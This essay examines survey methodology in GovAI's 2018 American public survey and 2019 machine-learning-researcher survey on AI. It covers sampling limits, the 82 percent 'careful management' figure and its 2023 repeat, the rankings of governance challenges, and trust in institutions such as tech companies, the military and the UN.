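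These replies only partly carry over to the 2019 survey. Grace is defending a median, which a small group of enthusiasts can hardly move, but percentages are more sensitive. If a tenth of the 2019 respondents had taken part only because they cared about AI safety, and all of them wanted it to have a higher priority, removing them would lower the share who wanted this from 68 to 64 percent. The team asked respondents in 2019 how familiar they were with AI safety research, so it could look at the least familiar ones separately, much as AI Impacts did. That would probably lower the figure for pre-publication review, because support for it rose with familiarity.

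Grace concedes that her own checks don't establish whether non-response biased the AI Impacts surveys. She lists it among their main weaknesses and suggests measuring its effect by paying some people much more than $50 to respond.

### Who was never on the list

The 2019 survey would not have been representative of everyone who works on AI even if everyone contacted had responded. Zhang and colleagues say the list of researchers contacted has too few who focus on products. They say it may also overrepresent machine learning compared with other approaches to AI, and theory compared with applied work. They suggest that future surveys include AI ethicists and social scientists who study the technology's effects.

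The respondents lived in 27 countries. Of the 452 whose country of residence is known, 209 lived in the United States and 54 in the United Kingdom. Only 21 lived in China, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion among researchers there. Men made up 91 percent of respondents, leaving fewer than 50 people to represent everyone else. The imbalance mostly reflects the field itself, since 89 percent of non-respondents were also men.

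Outsiders can do little to correct for any of this, because the team promised respondents privacy and told the ethics boards overseeing the research that it would not share individual answers. The published group averages allow only rough recalculations. Without the individual records, outsiders cannot reweight the sample by several traits at once or determine whether the 84 returning respondents are among the 524.

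## Support for AI and the finding that 82 percent want it carefully managed

The 2018 public survey first defined AI for respondents as computer systems that do things people normally need intelligence to do, and added that these systems can work without explicit human instructions. Each respondent then saw five current uses of AI, chosen at random from a list of 14, and said how much they supported or opposed developing AI.

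Forty-one percent of respondents supported developing AI, 22 percent opposed it, 28 percent took neither side and 10 percent didn't know, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's January 2019 report. Thirteen percent were strongly in favour and 9 percent were strongly against. The average answer was 0.25 on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

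In the Centre's 2018 survey, supporters of AI outnumbered opponents by almost two to one but were not a majority. Measured support depends partly on the other answers a poll offers or reports. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll, 51 percent of Americans supported continuing AI research and 31 percent opposed it. Supporters led by about 20 points in both polls, but the share taking neither side was 18 percent in 2017 and 37 percent in 2018. Northeastern University and Gallup reported that 77 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on work and life over the next ten years and 23 percent expected a negative one. Those shares add up to 100 percent, so they include no undecided respondents.

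Opinion of AI may have become less favorable since then. In 2025, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reported that, across 25 countries, more people were concerned than excited about the use of AI, though people can be concerned about AI and still want it developed.

### Who supported developing AI

Support for developing AI varied most with education and income. Fifty-seven percent of people with a four-year college degree supported it, compared with 29 percent of those with a high school education or less. Support was 59 percent among people in households earning more than $100,000 a year and 33 percent among those in households earning less than $30,000. Thirty-five percent of women supported developing AI, which implies that roughly 47 percent of men did.

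These groups overlap, because graduates tend to earn more and men are more likely to have programmed. Zhang and Dafoe therefore ran a multiple regression, which estimates the difference associated with one trait among people who are alike on the others. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results* gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. One standard deviation here is about 1.1 points on the five-point scale. The statistically significant differences were:

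| Group | Compared with | Difference in support (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing or programming experience | No such experience | +0.30 |
| Democrats | Republicans | +0.20 |
| Four-year college degree | High school or less | +0.18 |
| Men | Women | +0.17 |
| Household income above $100,000 | Below $30,000 | +0.16 |
| No religious affiliation | Christians | +0.16 |
| Aged 38–53 | Under 38 | −0.16 |
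| Aged 54–72 | Under 38 | −0.18 |

The largest of these differences, for computing experience, is only about a third of a point on the five-point scale. A degree in computer science or engineering added almost nothing to it, so the 56 percent support among degree holders probably reflects their general computing experience and college education. People with some college education but no four-year degree were no more supportive than those who had stopped at high school.

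Together, the traits explained only about a tenth of the variation in support, if the regression's published F statistic is the conventional kind. Most of the disagreement about AI was therefore between people of similar age, education, income and politics.

Zhang and Dafoe suggested that some groups were less enthusiastic because automation threatened their jobs more. An OECD analysis had found that in rich countries the jobs of women, people with little education and low-paid workers were at higher risk. But the regression showed no detectable difference in support between people with and without jobs, even though those without jobs had none to lose. The difference between men and women may also have another explanation, since American women were more likely than men to oppose fracking and new nuclear power stations and to think genetically modified food unsafe, and none of these mainly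 threatens jobs.

### What the 14 examples may have done

The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire* lists the uses of AI that respondents might have seen, including translating languages, diagnosing diseases, blocking spam, detecting plagiarism, playing computer games, helping with legal research and spotting abusive messages on social media. None involved weapons, police work, hiring or decisions about credit and welfare.

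A few of the uses are more controversial than they sound. "Identify people from their photos" is facial recognition, and predicting what people will buy online usually means collecting data about them. But the list presented all 14 as useful or harmless and mentioned no drawbacks.

Seeing these examples probably raised support, especially among people who had barely thought about AI. Nobody can say by how much, because every respondent saw five examples, leaving no comparison group. Since the examples were selected at random, an analyst with records of who saw what could check whether a particular one, such as disease diagnosis, made people more favourable. About 714 people should have seen any given example and about 1,286 should not have, so the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 5 points. This test would compare the examples with one another, but it could not show how people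 would have answered after reading about autonomous weapons or biased hiring software.

The survey began with questions on global risks, and 573 respondents rated the likelihood and severity of widespread harm from AI before they reached the question on support. These respondents were randomly assigned the AI risk item, so comparing them with everyone else would show whether answering it lowered their support.

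### The careful-management statement

The survey's most quoted result came from the next question, which Zhang and Dafoe took from Special Eurobarometer 460, a 2017 survey of almost 28,000 Europeans. The Europeans were asked how far they agreed that "Robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management." Zhang and Dafoe asked a third of their respondents about AI and robots, a third about AI alone and a third about robots alone.

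| Technology in the statement | Respondents | Totally agree | Tend to agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 667 | 53.5% | 30.9% | 4.5% | 11.1% |
| Robots | 677 | 51.7% | 30.3% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| AI and robots | 656 | 51.4% | 30.1% | 5.4% | 13.1% |

The differences between the versions were small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe therefore combined all 2,000 answers and reported that 82 percent of Americans agreed and 6 percent disagreed.

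The Centre later gave the 2018 figure as 83 percent because it rounded differently. In the combined sample, about 52.2 percent totally agreed and 30.4 percent tended to agree. Rounding these numbers before adding them gives 82, while adding them first gives 82.6, which rounds to 83. The figure for AI alone was 84 percent.

Agreement in the European Union was 88 percent, and only Hungary and Romania had lower agreement than the United States. Zhang and Dafoe thought this was partly because more Americans had answered "don't know" (12 percent, compared with 5 percent of Europeans). That difference accounts for all of the gap with the EU average, since 93 percent of those who gave an opinion agreed in both the EU and the United States. Eurobarometer's interviewers questioned people face to face, while YouGov's panel members saw "I don't know" on a screen next to the other answers.

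### Why so many people agree

A statement like this one attracts acquiescence, or automatic agreement, as the Centre has conceded. In a footnote to *Preliminary Survey Results*, an April 2023 report on a survey that repeated the question, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues wrote that the question "invites consent from respondents". The 2018 survey could not measure this effect because its three versions of the statement differed only in the technology they named, and none stated the opposite, such as "AI needs no special management".

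Acquiescence alone is unlikely to have created the majority, though. Suppose that a share a of respondents agree with anything, and that a share t of the others really do think AI requires careful management. The share who agree is then:

a + (1 − a) × t

In 2018, 82.6 percent of respondents agreed that AI should be carefully managed. If a fifth of all respondents agreed automatically, then 78 percent of the rest agreed, since (0.826 − 0.2) / 0.8 ≈ 0.78. A fifth is probably too high. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a research review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), cites Pew's finding that 4 to 7 percent of people in opt-in polls give bogus answers that lean positive. Even if 7 percent agreed automatically, 81 percent of the rest agreed.

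The answer options may have mattered more. When asked whether they supported developing AI, 28 percent of respondents chose "neither support nor oppose". The question about careful management had no neutral option, so people without a firm view had to agree, disagree or say they didn't know, and "tend to agree" is an easy choice for them.

The larger problem is that agreeing with the statement commits a person to very little. Few people would argue that any powerful technology should be managed carelessly. The statement also doesn't specify who should manage AI, how they should do it or what it might cost. An engineer who wants companies to test their own products can agree with it, and so can someone who wants the government to ban those products. A fourth version about a familiar technology, such as lifts or refrigerators, would have made the other three more informative. If 80 percent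 of people thought that those required careful management too, we could learn little from the AI result about how people view AI in particular.

Most respondents who agreed that AI should be carefully managed did not oppose developing it. Only 22 percent of all respondents opposed developing AI, so even if all of them agreed with careful management, another 61 percent of the sample agreed without opposing development.

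In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) tested whether people who want AI carefully managed mean that the government should regulate it. In spring 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 master's students who had just taken a graduate course in AI. They used the Centre's definition of AI, with five of its 14 examples, and asked separately whether AI should be "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government". Both groups strongly supported careful management. Support for government regulation outweighed opposition, but the 2025 review by Dreksler and colleagues describes it as "far lower" than support for careful management.

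The students supported careful management more than the public did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, but the two groups' support for government regulation was almost identical. The students were also much keener on using AI. If careful management meant the same thing as regulation, the students should have supported regulation more too, so they may have been thinking of the sort of care that engineers take. Brookings' *Public opinion lessons for AI regulation* draws a similar distinction, reporting that an overwhelming majority of Americans want careful management but that the public disagrees about how to regulate particular uses.

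The 82 percent figure is good evidence that few Americans in 2018 thought AI could safely be left alone, but it cannot show that the public wanted a law, a regulator or slower development.

### The 2023 repeat

In January and February 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Dreksler and colleagues put the statement about AI to 4,000 Americans and 9,350 Europeans. YouGov again ran the American survey, and Deltapoll surveyed the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Poland, Romania, Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden. A third of the European respondents were British, so the team weighted the countries by population.

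Ninety-one percent of Americans agreed that AI should be carefully managed, up from 83 percent in 2018, and the share who totally agreed rose from 52 to 71 percent. In Europe, 92 percent agreed. Dreksler and colleagues concluded that the consensus was strong and growing. They argued that repeating the question partly addressed the problem of acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement they are given. Since the question invites agreement every time it is asked, a rise between two surveys should still reflect a change in opinion.

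That argument works if the conditions stay the same, but several changed. The 2018 figure of 83 percent combines the three versions of the statement, whereas everyone in 2023 saw the version about AI. Agreement with that version was already 84 percent in 2018, so the rise was between 6 and 7 points instead of 8.

The share of Americans who said "don't know" also fell by 6 points, from about 12 percent to about 6. The table shows what this means for the rise in agreement. The 2023 figures for "tend to agree", "disagree" and "don't know" are calculated from the published shares and changes.

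| Answer | 2018, all versions | 2018, AI only | 2023, AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totally agree | 52% | 54% | 71% |
| Tend to agree | 30% | 31% | about 20% |
| Disagree | 6% | 4% | about 3% |
| Don't know | 12% | 11% | about 6% |
| Agree, among people with an opinion | 93% | 95% | about 96% |

Most of the rise in agreement corresponds to a fall in undecided answers, and very little to a fall in disagreement. Few people disagreed in the first place, so disagreement could not fall much. Among people who had an opinion about AI specifically, agreement rose by only a point or so. Dreksler and colleagues mention the fall in "don't know" answers as a sign that people had become surer of their views, which is plausible after five years of news about AI but is different from people switching from disagreement to agreement.

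The 19-point rise in strong agreement is better evidence that opinion changed. Even if everyone who left the "don't know" group had moved to "totally agree", that would explain only 6 of those points. Among people with an opinion about AI, the share who totally agreed rose from 60 percent to about 75 percent, far more than sampling error could produce.

Even so, respondents in 2018 had just read about five useful things that AI could do, while the definition that Dreksler and colleagues give for 2023 has no examples. Without them, people in 2023 may have felt more strongly that AI needed careful management.

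The 2023 analysis also excluded anyone who failed both attention checks, which test whether respondents are reading the questions. Zhang and Dafoe reported no such exclusion in 2018, although they knew that some respondents were inattentive. The median respondent took 13 minutes to finish, but the mean was 105 minutes, and people with unusually short or long times ticked fewer boxes in another question. Inattentive respondents may click "don't know" or answer at random, so excluding them would tend to raise agreement. The effect in the United States was probably small, since YouGov's final sample of 4,000 came from 4,095 respondents.

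The exclusions were much larger in Europe, where they removed 1,150 of the 10,500 people surveyed, or 11 percent. Agreement rose there too, from 88 percent in the 2017 Eurobarometer to 92 percent, and the share who totally agreed rose from 53 to 68 percent. The share answering "don't know" stayed about the same, so a fall in undecided people can't explain the increase. The choice of countries can't explain much of it either, because average agreement in the same ten countries was 89 percent in 2017.

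Other differences could explain a rise of 3 or 4 points. The 2017 statement covered robots as well as AI, and Eurobarometer interviewed people in person. Deltapoll's European samples were weighted within each country only by age and gender, not by education, although Europeans with more years of schooling had been more positive about AI in 2017.

### The 775 people who answered twice

The 2023 American sample included 775 people who had also taken part in 2018. Comparing their answers from the two years could remove much of the uncertainty about the rise, because differences between the two samples wouldn't affect the result. If these people were typical, about 90 of them said "don't know" in 2018. The team could separate new opinions from changed ones by counting how many of those 90 later agreed and how many people moved from "tend to agree" to "totally agree". However, people who stay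 on an online panel for five years may be unusual.

In April 2023, Dreksler and colleagues promised a full report containing this comparison, the complete questionnaire, the code and an assessment of how to interpret such high agreement. The report does not appear to have been published. In January 2025, the Centre's review of public opinion, which had the same lead author, still cited only the preliminary post for the 2023 survey. The review also found no regular survey tracking American attitudes to AI, so the comparison between 2018 and 2023 remains one of the few based on nearly identical questions.

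## Which AI problems the public and researchers rated most important

Both surveys listed 13 problems that AI raises, which Zhang and Dafoe call governance challenges. Each respondent saw five of them and rated how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage each one carefully over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

Before rating a challenge's importance, members of the public estimated how likely it was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, first in the United States and then around the world. They chose from seven ranges, from under 5 percent to over 95 percent, and Zhang and Dafoe averaged the midpoints. The machine learning researchers rated only importance.

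| Challenge | Likelihood, US | Likelihood, world | Importance, public | Importance, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 67% | 69% | 2.62 | 2.55 |
| Cyber attacks using AI | 66% | 69% | 2.59 | 2.40 |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 62% | 2.58 | 2.47 |
| Surveillance | 69% | 71% | 2.56 | 2.53 |
| Safety of self-driving vehicles | 62% | 61% | 2.56 | 2.58 |
| Value alignment (AI that is safe and respects human values) | 60% | 64% | 2.55 | 2.35 |
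| Bias in hiring | 60% | 62% | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| Bias in criminal justice | 56% | 58% | 2.53 | 2.59 |
| Fake and harmful online content | 69% | 71% | 2.53 | 2.47 |
| Accuracy of disease diagnosis | 60% | 63% | 2.52 | 2.45 |
| US–China rivalry | 60% | 63% | 2.52 | 1.77 |
| Unemployment caused by automation | 62% | 65% | 2.50 | 2.27 |
| Critical system failure | 55% | 58% | 2.47 | 2.57 |

### What the public put first

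Zhang and Dafoe write in their summary that Americans considered surveillance, fake content, cyber attacks and data privacy both the most likely and the most important challenges. All four were prominent in the news at the time. They ranked highest for likelihood, but fake content tied for eighth in importance, behind autonomous weapons and self-driving vehicles.

The summary lists the challenges in the same order as an appendix table that ranks them by worldwide likelihood multiplied by importance. This ranking mostly reflects likelihood, because the highest likelihood is more than 20 percent above the lowest, while the highest importance rating is only 6 percent above the lowest.

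Of 13 AI challenges, Americans thought autonomous weapons the least likely to affect many people in the United States, yet rated them third in importance. They thought these weapons 7.6 percentage points more likely to affect people around the world than people in the United States. For most other challenges, that difference was 2 to 4 points.

The highest and lowest importance ratings differ by only 0.15 points, and between 53 and 64 percent of respondents called each challenge "very important". The margin of error on the difference between two challenges is about 0.07 points, so much of the order in the middle of the list could be due to chance.

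The way "don't know" answers were counted slightly narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest average ratings. The published averages fit the answers in GovAI's questionnaire only if each "don't know" was counted as the average rating across all 13 challenges. Among people who gave a rating, the gap was 0.17 points.

This question, like the statement about careful management, encourages agreement. Fathom, a group that polls Americans about AI, notes in its article *AI Governance* that asking whether child safety matters brings near-universal support. Respondents could also rate one problem "very important" without lowering their ratings of the others. The survey would have measured priorities more directly if respondents had divided a fixed budget among their five challenges.

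### Age and technical background

Ratings varied more by age than by challenge. According to Zhang and Dafoe, 85 percent of respondents aged 73 or over considered each challenge very important, compared with 40 percent of those under 38, a difference of 45 points. That share differed by only 11 points between the challenges rated most and least important.

Older people may worry more about AI, which would fit their lower support for developing it. They may also just be more likely to choose the top of a scale. An analyst could test this second explanation by checking whether older respondents also chose the most extreme answers on unrelated subjects, such as the severity of natural disasters.

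In Zhang and Dafoe's regressions, people with degrees in computer science or engineering rated the challenges 0.35 points lower in importance, while programming or other computing experience made almost no difference. Experience was associated with greater support for AI, but a degree hardly was. These results don't support Zhang and Dafoe's suggestion that degree holders' lower concern about the challenges could explain why they were more supportive of AI.

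The regression allowed the effect of age or education to vary by challenge. If Zhang and Dafoe coded it in the usual way, the 0.35 applies to ratings of hiring bias, the baseline challenge. The published charts show effects in the same direction for the other challenges, but their size may differ.

### The researchers' ranking

In the 2019 survey, 430 researchers rated the importance of AI challenges, and each challenge received between 147 and 179 ratings. They rated bias in criminal justice most important, followed by self-driving vehicles, critical system failure, data privacy, and surveillance. The order of these five means little because their scores are within 0.06 points of one another.

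The researchers rated value alignment, unemployment, hiring bias and US–China rivalry significantly below the safety of self-driving vehicles. They rated US–China rivalry far below the other three. The public's ratings contain no gap that large.

Both groups rated nearly every issue between "somewhat" and "very" important, which is better evidence of agreement than the overlap between their top fives. Zhang and colleagues call that overlap "considerable" because data privacy, surveillance and self-driving vehicles are in both lists. It is weak evidence, since two sets of five drawn at random from 13 items would share at least three about a quarter of the time.

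The researchers also differed somewhat among themselves. The 42 who took their first degree in Europe gave surveillance an average of 2.81, while the 27 who took theirs in China gave it 2.10. These groups are small, but the difference is too large to put down to sampling error. Men, who were the great majority of respondents, rated the challenges about 0.28 points lower than other researchers.

### Two different questionnaires

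The two groups read different descriptions and used different rating scales. Researchers saw one line per problem and answered with a slider that allowed decimals. Members of the public saw a title and a paragraph explaining the problem, often with a sentence beginning "Some worry". They chose one of four answers, just after estimating how many people the problem would affect.

For ten of the challenges, the titles at least meant the same thing. The other three differed in substance:

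| Challenge | What the public read | What the researchers read |
|---|---|---|
| US–China rivalry | "Prevent escalation of a U.S.-China AI arms race", with a warning about accidents involving cyber and nuclear weapons | "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" |
| Autonomous weapons | "Ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons", with a warning about mass violence | "Develop treaties to prevent the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons" |
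| Critical system failure | Failures or accidents that some fear could kill "10 percent or more of all humans" | Failures such as a regional power cut lasting several days or a trillion-dollar market crash |

Zhang and colleagues plotted both groups' answers in one chart under shared labels, such as "U.S.–China competition". A reader who sees only the chart would assume the two groups rated the same thing.

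### Which differences survive

The largest differences are below, with margins of error calculated from the published standard errors. A minus sign means researchers gave the lower rating.

| Challenge | Researchers minus public | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| US–China rivalry | −0.75 | 0.15 |
| Hiring bias | −0.36 | 0.13 |
| Unemployment | −0.23 | 0.13 |
| Value alignment | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| Cyber attacks | −0.19 | 0.11 |
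| Autonomous weapons | −0.11 | 0.12 |
| Critical system failure | +0.10 | 0.11 |

Zhang and colleagues write that researchers placed slightly more importance than the public on critical system failure, criminal justice bias and self-driving vehicles, but all three differences are within their margins of error. Even a larger difference on system failure wouldn't show that researchers worry more about catastrophes, because one group was rating mass death and the other a power cut. The paper's text doesn't mention the difference on cyber attacks, which is about as large as the one on value alignment.

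The difference on hiring bias is the most trustworthy, because both groups also rated a closely comparable item, bias in criminal justice. The public read nearly identical paragraphs about the two. The one on criminal justice mentions "less biased hiring decisions", apparently copied from the other. The researchers read two single-line descriptions that differed only in naming hiring or criminal justice. The public rated the two items almost equally, at 2.54 and 2.53, while the researchers gave hiring 2.18 and criminal justice 2.59. Longer descriptions or a different answer scale would have affected both items alike, so they can't easily explain why only the researchers rated them differently.

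Researchers may have rated hiring bias as less important than the public did because of technical training in general, or the kind of person who chooses it, rather than expertise in machine learning. Americans with computing or engineering degrees seem to have rated it about 0.35 points lower than otherwise similar people did, which is almost exactly the difference between researchers and the public.

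The differences on unemployment, value alignment and cyber attacks are less certain. On the ten challenges with matching titles, researchers' ratings were on average 0.11 points lower than the public's. If the explanatory paragraphs, likelihood questions and answer format together raised every public rating by that small amount, the remaining differences on these three challenges would be between 0.08 and 0.12 points, all within their margins of error. Nobody knows whether these features had such an effect.

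US–China rivalry is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues warn that their phrasing may have lowered researchers' rating, since researchers could believe the risks are real but doubt that careful management by companies and governments would help. The public was asked about careful management too, so this explanation works only if researchers doubted its value more than the public did.

The difference between the descriptions is a more obvious problem. An arms race that might set off nuclear weapons is dangerous, whereas "competition" can be harmless or even useful, and this surely accounts for some of the 0.75-point difference. Nationality explains less of it, because even researchers who had studied in the United States gave the item only 1.90. Those who had studied in China gave it 2.26, but there were only 17 of them.

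However, alarming wording did not guarantee a high rating, since the public gave its lowest score to critical system failure, which had the most alarming description. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference on US–China rivalry, which was twice as large as any other. Researchers probably did consider this problem less important than the public did, but the surveys can't show by how much. Giving a random half of either group the other group's wording would have made it possible to measure this.

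### Why the worst disaster came last

The value alignment item in the public survey described AI systems that might act against their users' values, for example by physically harming people. The critical system failure item described the possibility of a tenth of humanity dying, or about 760 million people in 2018. Americans rated critical system failure slightly less important than value alignment, at 2.47 compared with 2.55. The difference is about the size of its margin of error, but one would expect them to rate critical system failure as much more important.

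Zhang and Dafoe conclude that people were marking down the importance of unlikely disasters. On this reading, a rating reflects something like expected harm:

importance ≈ probability × harm if it happens

A terrible but improbable event can then score below a moderate and probable one.

The survey's likelihood figures are much too close together to explain this result. Respondents put the chance of value alignment problems affecting many Americans at 60 percent and the chance of system failures doing so at 55 percent. If misaligned systems harmed a million people, a failure that killed 760 million would have to be 760 times less likely to deserve the same importance rating.

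The likelihood question, though, asked only whether the challenge would affect "large numbers of people", which a failed hospital network could do. Someone might think such a failure likely and still put the chance of 760 million deaths at one in a million. Zhang and Dafoe's reading could be right, but it depends on the probability of the worst case, which they didn't measure.

The ratings of autonomous weapons are weak evidence against the idea that perceived likelihood explains how important people rated each problem. Respondents thought these weapons about as unlikely as system failures to affect many Americans, but rated them 0.11 points more important. Across all 13 challenges, the correlation between average importance and average likelihood is about 0.4 for the United States and 0.5 for the world. With so few challenges, either correlation could be due to chance.

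There are simpler explanations for the low rating. Fifty-three percent of respondents gave system failure a 3, the highest score available, so they could not rate it above other problems they had also scored 3. Others may not have believed the description. The question asked about managing the problem, and some may have thought a disaster on that scale would be terrible but impossible for companies and governments to manage.

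Such ratings are a poor basis for ranking catastrophic risks under any of these explanations. A low score doesn't mean people would accept the disaster or think preventing it deserves little effort. If Zhang and Dafoe are right that the scores already account for probability, multiplying them by likelihood, as their appendix does, counts probability twice and ranks unlikely disasters even lower.

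To rank catastrophic risks, a survey would need separate questions about how likely each event is, how bad it would be, and how much people would give up to prevent it. An analyst could partly test the authors' interpretation with the existing data by checking whether, among the 660 people who rated the importance of critical system failure, those who thought it less likely also thought it less important.

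## Which institutions the public and researchers trusted with AI

Both surveys included questions about who could be trusted with AI, but the wording differed. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans how much confidence they had in an institution to develop AI "in the best interests of the public", and how much they had in it to manage AI's development and use in the public's interest. Answers ranged from "no confidence" (scored 0) to "a great deal" (scored 3).

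Only seven items were on both lists: Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, "tech companies" in general and a research organisation like CERN. Zhang and Dafoe thought one of the two questions was inappropriate for some institutions, so they asked about the US military, the intelligence agencies, NATO, university researchers and non-profits only as developers of AI, and about the United Nations, the federal government and scientific associations only as managers of it.

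The machine learning researchers answered a single question in 2019. They had to imagine that an organisation was "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI" and rate how much they trusted it to do so in the public's best interests. The scale again ran from 0 to 3, with "trust" in place of "confidence". In all, 434 researchers gave 2,288 ratings, about five each.

### The public's answers

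The table shows the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in each institution. Where two figures appear under "don't know", the first is for developing AI and the second for managing it.

| Institution | To develop AI | To manage AI | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | not asked | 15% |
| US military | 49% | not asked | 12% |
| Tech companies | 44% | 42% | 12%, 13% |
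| Microsoft | 44% | 38% | 11%, 15% |
| Research organisation like CERN | 41% | 37% | 19%, 18% |
| Amazon | 40% | 35% | 12%, 15% |
| Non-profits such as OpenAI | 40% | not asked | 23% |
| Google | 39% | 33% | 13%, 14% |
| Partnership on AI | not asked | 39% | 19% |
| Scientific associations such as AAAI | not asked | 38% | 21% |
| National Security Agency | 38% | not asked | 13% |
| Apple | 37% | 33% | 14%, 14% |
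| FBI | 35% | not asked | 12% |
| CIA | 35% | not asked | 13% |
| US civilian government | 30% | not asked | 14% |
| NATO | 30% | not asked | 21% |
| United Nations | not asked | 29% | 13% |
| US federal government | not asked | 27% | 13% |
| US state governments | not asked | 27% | 12% |
| Facebook | 19% | 21% | 13%, 13% |

In their text, Zhang and Dafoe say that 41 percent trusted tech companies to manage AI and 26 percent trusted the federal government, but the detailed answers add up to 41.8 and 27.1 percent.

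On both questions, Americans had more confidence in tech companies than in civilian government, by about 15 points. Facebook came last on both, and 41 percent of respondents had no confidence in it to develop AI.

The military was the exception to the low ratings for government, leading the civilian government by about 20 points as a developer of AI. The survey did not include a question about whether the military should also manage AI. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) mistakenly reported the ratings of universities (50 percent) and the military (49 percent) for developing AI as ratings for managing it. The mistake matters because people generally gave lower ratings for managing AI. Of the seven items on both lists, only Facebook scored higher for managing, and the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

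These ratings may have had little to do with AI. Zhang and Dafoe point out that in a 2016 Pew survey, large majorities trusted the military and scientists to act in the public interest, while 73 percent had little or no confidence in elected officials. Respondents who had barely thought about AI could have relied on these general opinions. Zhang and Dafoe could have measured how much of the ranking was specific to AI by asking a random half of the sample how much they trusted the same institutions with an unrelated task, such as running a vaccination programme.

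People can also give an institution a low rating for different reasons. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of attitudes to AI regulation, separates an institution's perceived competence from its perceived benevolence and integrity. One person might doubt the federal government because they think officials don't understand AI, and another might doubt Facebook because they think it would put profit first. Both would tick "not too much confidence", but better-trained officials would reassure only the first. Zhang and Dafoe acknowledged that their questions focused on the public interest, and suggested that later surveys also measure competence, transparency and honesty.

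### Institutions known only from a caption

Few Americans in 2018 would have recognised AAAI or OpenAI. The questionnaire included short explanations of NATO, CERN, OpenAI and AAAI, but respondents saw each one only if they moved the mouse over the name. Zhang and Dafoe do not report how many did.

Some of the captions were flattering. OpenAI's described a non-profit that "seeks to develop safe AI", and AAAI's described an organisation that promotes "responsible use of AI". Google and Facebook had no captions, so respondents judged them on what they already knew. Zhang and Dafoe included CERN because some policy researchers wanted a politically neutral AI laboratory modelled on it, but its caption described a particle physics laboratory and did not mention AI.

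Many respondents answered "don't know" about non-profits such as OpenAI, as they did about AAAI, which lowers the share expressing confidence in them. Among all respondents, 40 percent had confidence in non-profits to develop AI, compared with 44 percent for tech companies. Among those who gave a rating, the figures were about equal, at 52 percent for non-profits and 51 percent for tech companies.

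Zhang and Dafoe write that university researchers were the only institution in which most Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence, but this counts everyone who said "don't know" as lacking confidence. Among people who gave a rating, 59 percent had confidence in university researchers to develop AI and 56 percent had confidence in the military. Close to half had confidence in tech companies, non-profits and the CERN-like organisation. Americans who had an opinion were therefore less distrustful than the published summary suggests.

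### The researchers' answers

The next table compares average ratings. The margins of error are mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 for the researchers and under 0.1 for the public.

| Institution | Public, to develop AI | Public, to manage AI | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific associations such as AAAI | not asked | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Research organisation like CERN | 1.42 | 1.27 | 2.08 |
| European Union | not asked | not asked | 1.98 |
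| Partnership on AI | not asked | 1.35 | 1.89 |
| United Nations | not asked | 1.06 | 1.74 |
| OpenAI | 1.44 (non-profits such as OpenAI) | not asked | 1.50 |
| Microsoft | 1.40 | 1.24 | 1.43 |
| DeepMind | not asked | not asked | 1.37 |
| Google | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Apple | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| US government | 1.16 (civilian) | 1.05 (federal) | 0.94 |
| Amazon | 1.33 | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| US military | 1.56 | not asked | 0.73 (working in the US) |
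| Tencent | not asked | not asked | 0.69 |
| Facebook | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Alibaba | not asked | not asked | 0.57 |
| Baidu | not asked | not asked | 0.50 |
| Chinese government | not asked | not asked | 0.38 |

Researchers trusted scientific and international organisations most. They gave low ratings to the Chinese companies, Facebook and armed forces. Researchers working outside the United States rated their own country's government at 1.33 and its military at 0.83.

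The researchers surveyed put the most trust in AAAI, an association of AI researchers, so they were rating a group made up largely of people like themselves. The questionnaire did not ask them to rate university researchers, whom the public trusted most, though that would have been an even clearer case of self-assessment.

Zhang and colleagues note that the organisations researchers trusted most played only a small part in developing and managing AI. Researchers may have valued these organisations' neutrality. But an organisation with no power over a technology has also had no chance to misuse it, and respondents had to imagine it with that power. The ratings don't show whether researchers would still trust a CERN for AI after its first controversial decision.

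Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between working in industry or academia and researchers' level of trust, after allowing for which organisations each person had rated and for gender and location. Industry researchers rated their trust in Google at 1.25 and academics rated theirs at 1.40, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The military and the United Nations

The two groups disagreed most about the US military. Americans gave it a trust score of 1.56, level with university researchers at the top of their list, while machine learning researchers working in the United States gave it 0.73. The researchers' score comes from only 56 people, because the team showed the item only to some of those working in the United States or China. The margin of error is 0.20 on that score and about 0.21 on the difference between the groups. The difference is 0.83, so the small sample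 can't account for it.

Different wording can't account for much of the gap in the military's ratings either. The public rated the military only on developing AI, and the seven institutions it rated on both developing and managing AI scored about 0.1 lower, on average, for managing it. Subtracting 0.1 from the military's rating would still leave it at about twice the researchers' figure.

Nationality probably explains some of the gap. Of all respondents, 54 percent worked in North America but only 27 percent had taken their first degree there, so many of the 56 who rated the US military were probably rating a foreign one. The 17 respondents with a first degree from the United States gave it 0.92, with a margin of about 0.4, which is higher than 0.73 but still well below the public's rating. Researchers elsewhere rated their own armed forces equally low, which also suggests that the distrust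 was not specific to America or to foreigners. It is consistent with many of these researchers being reluctant to do military work.

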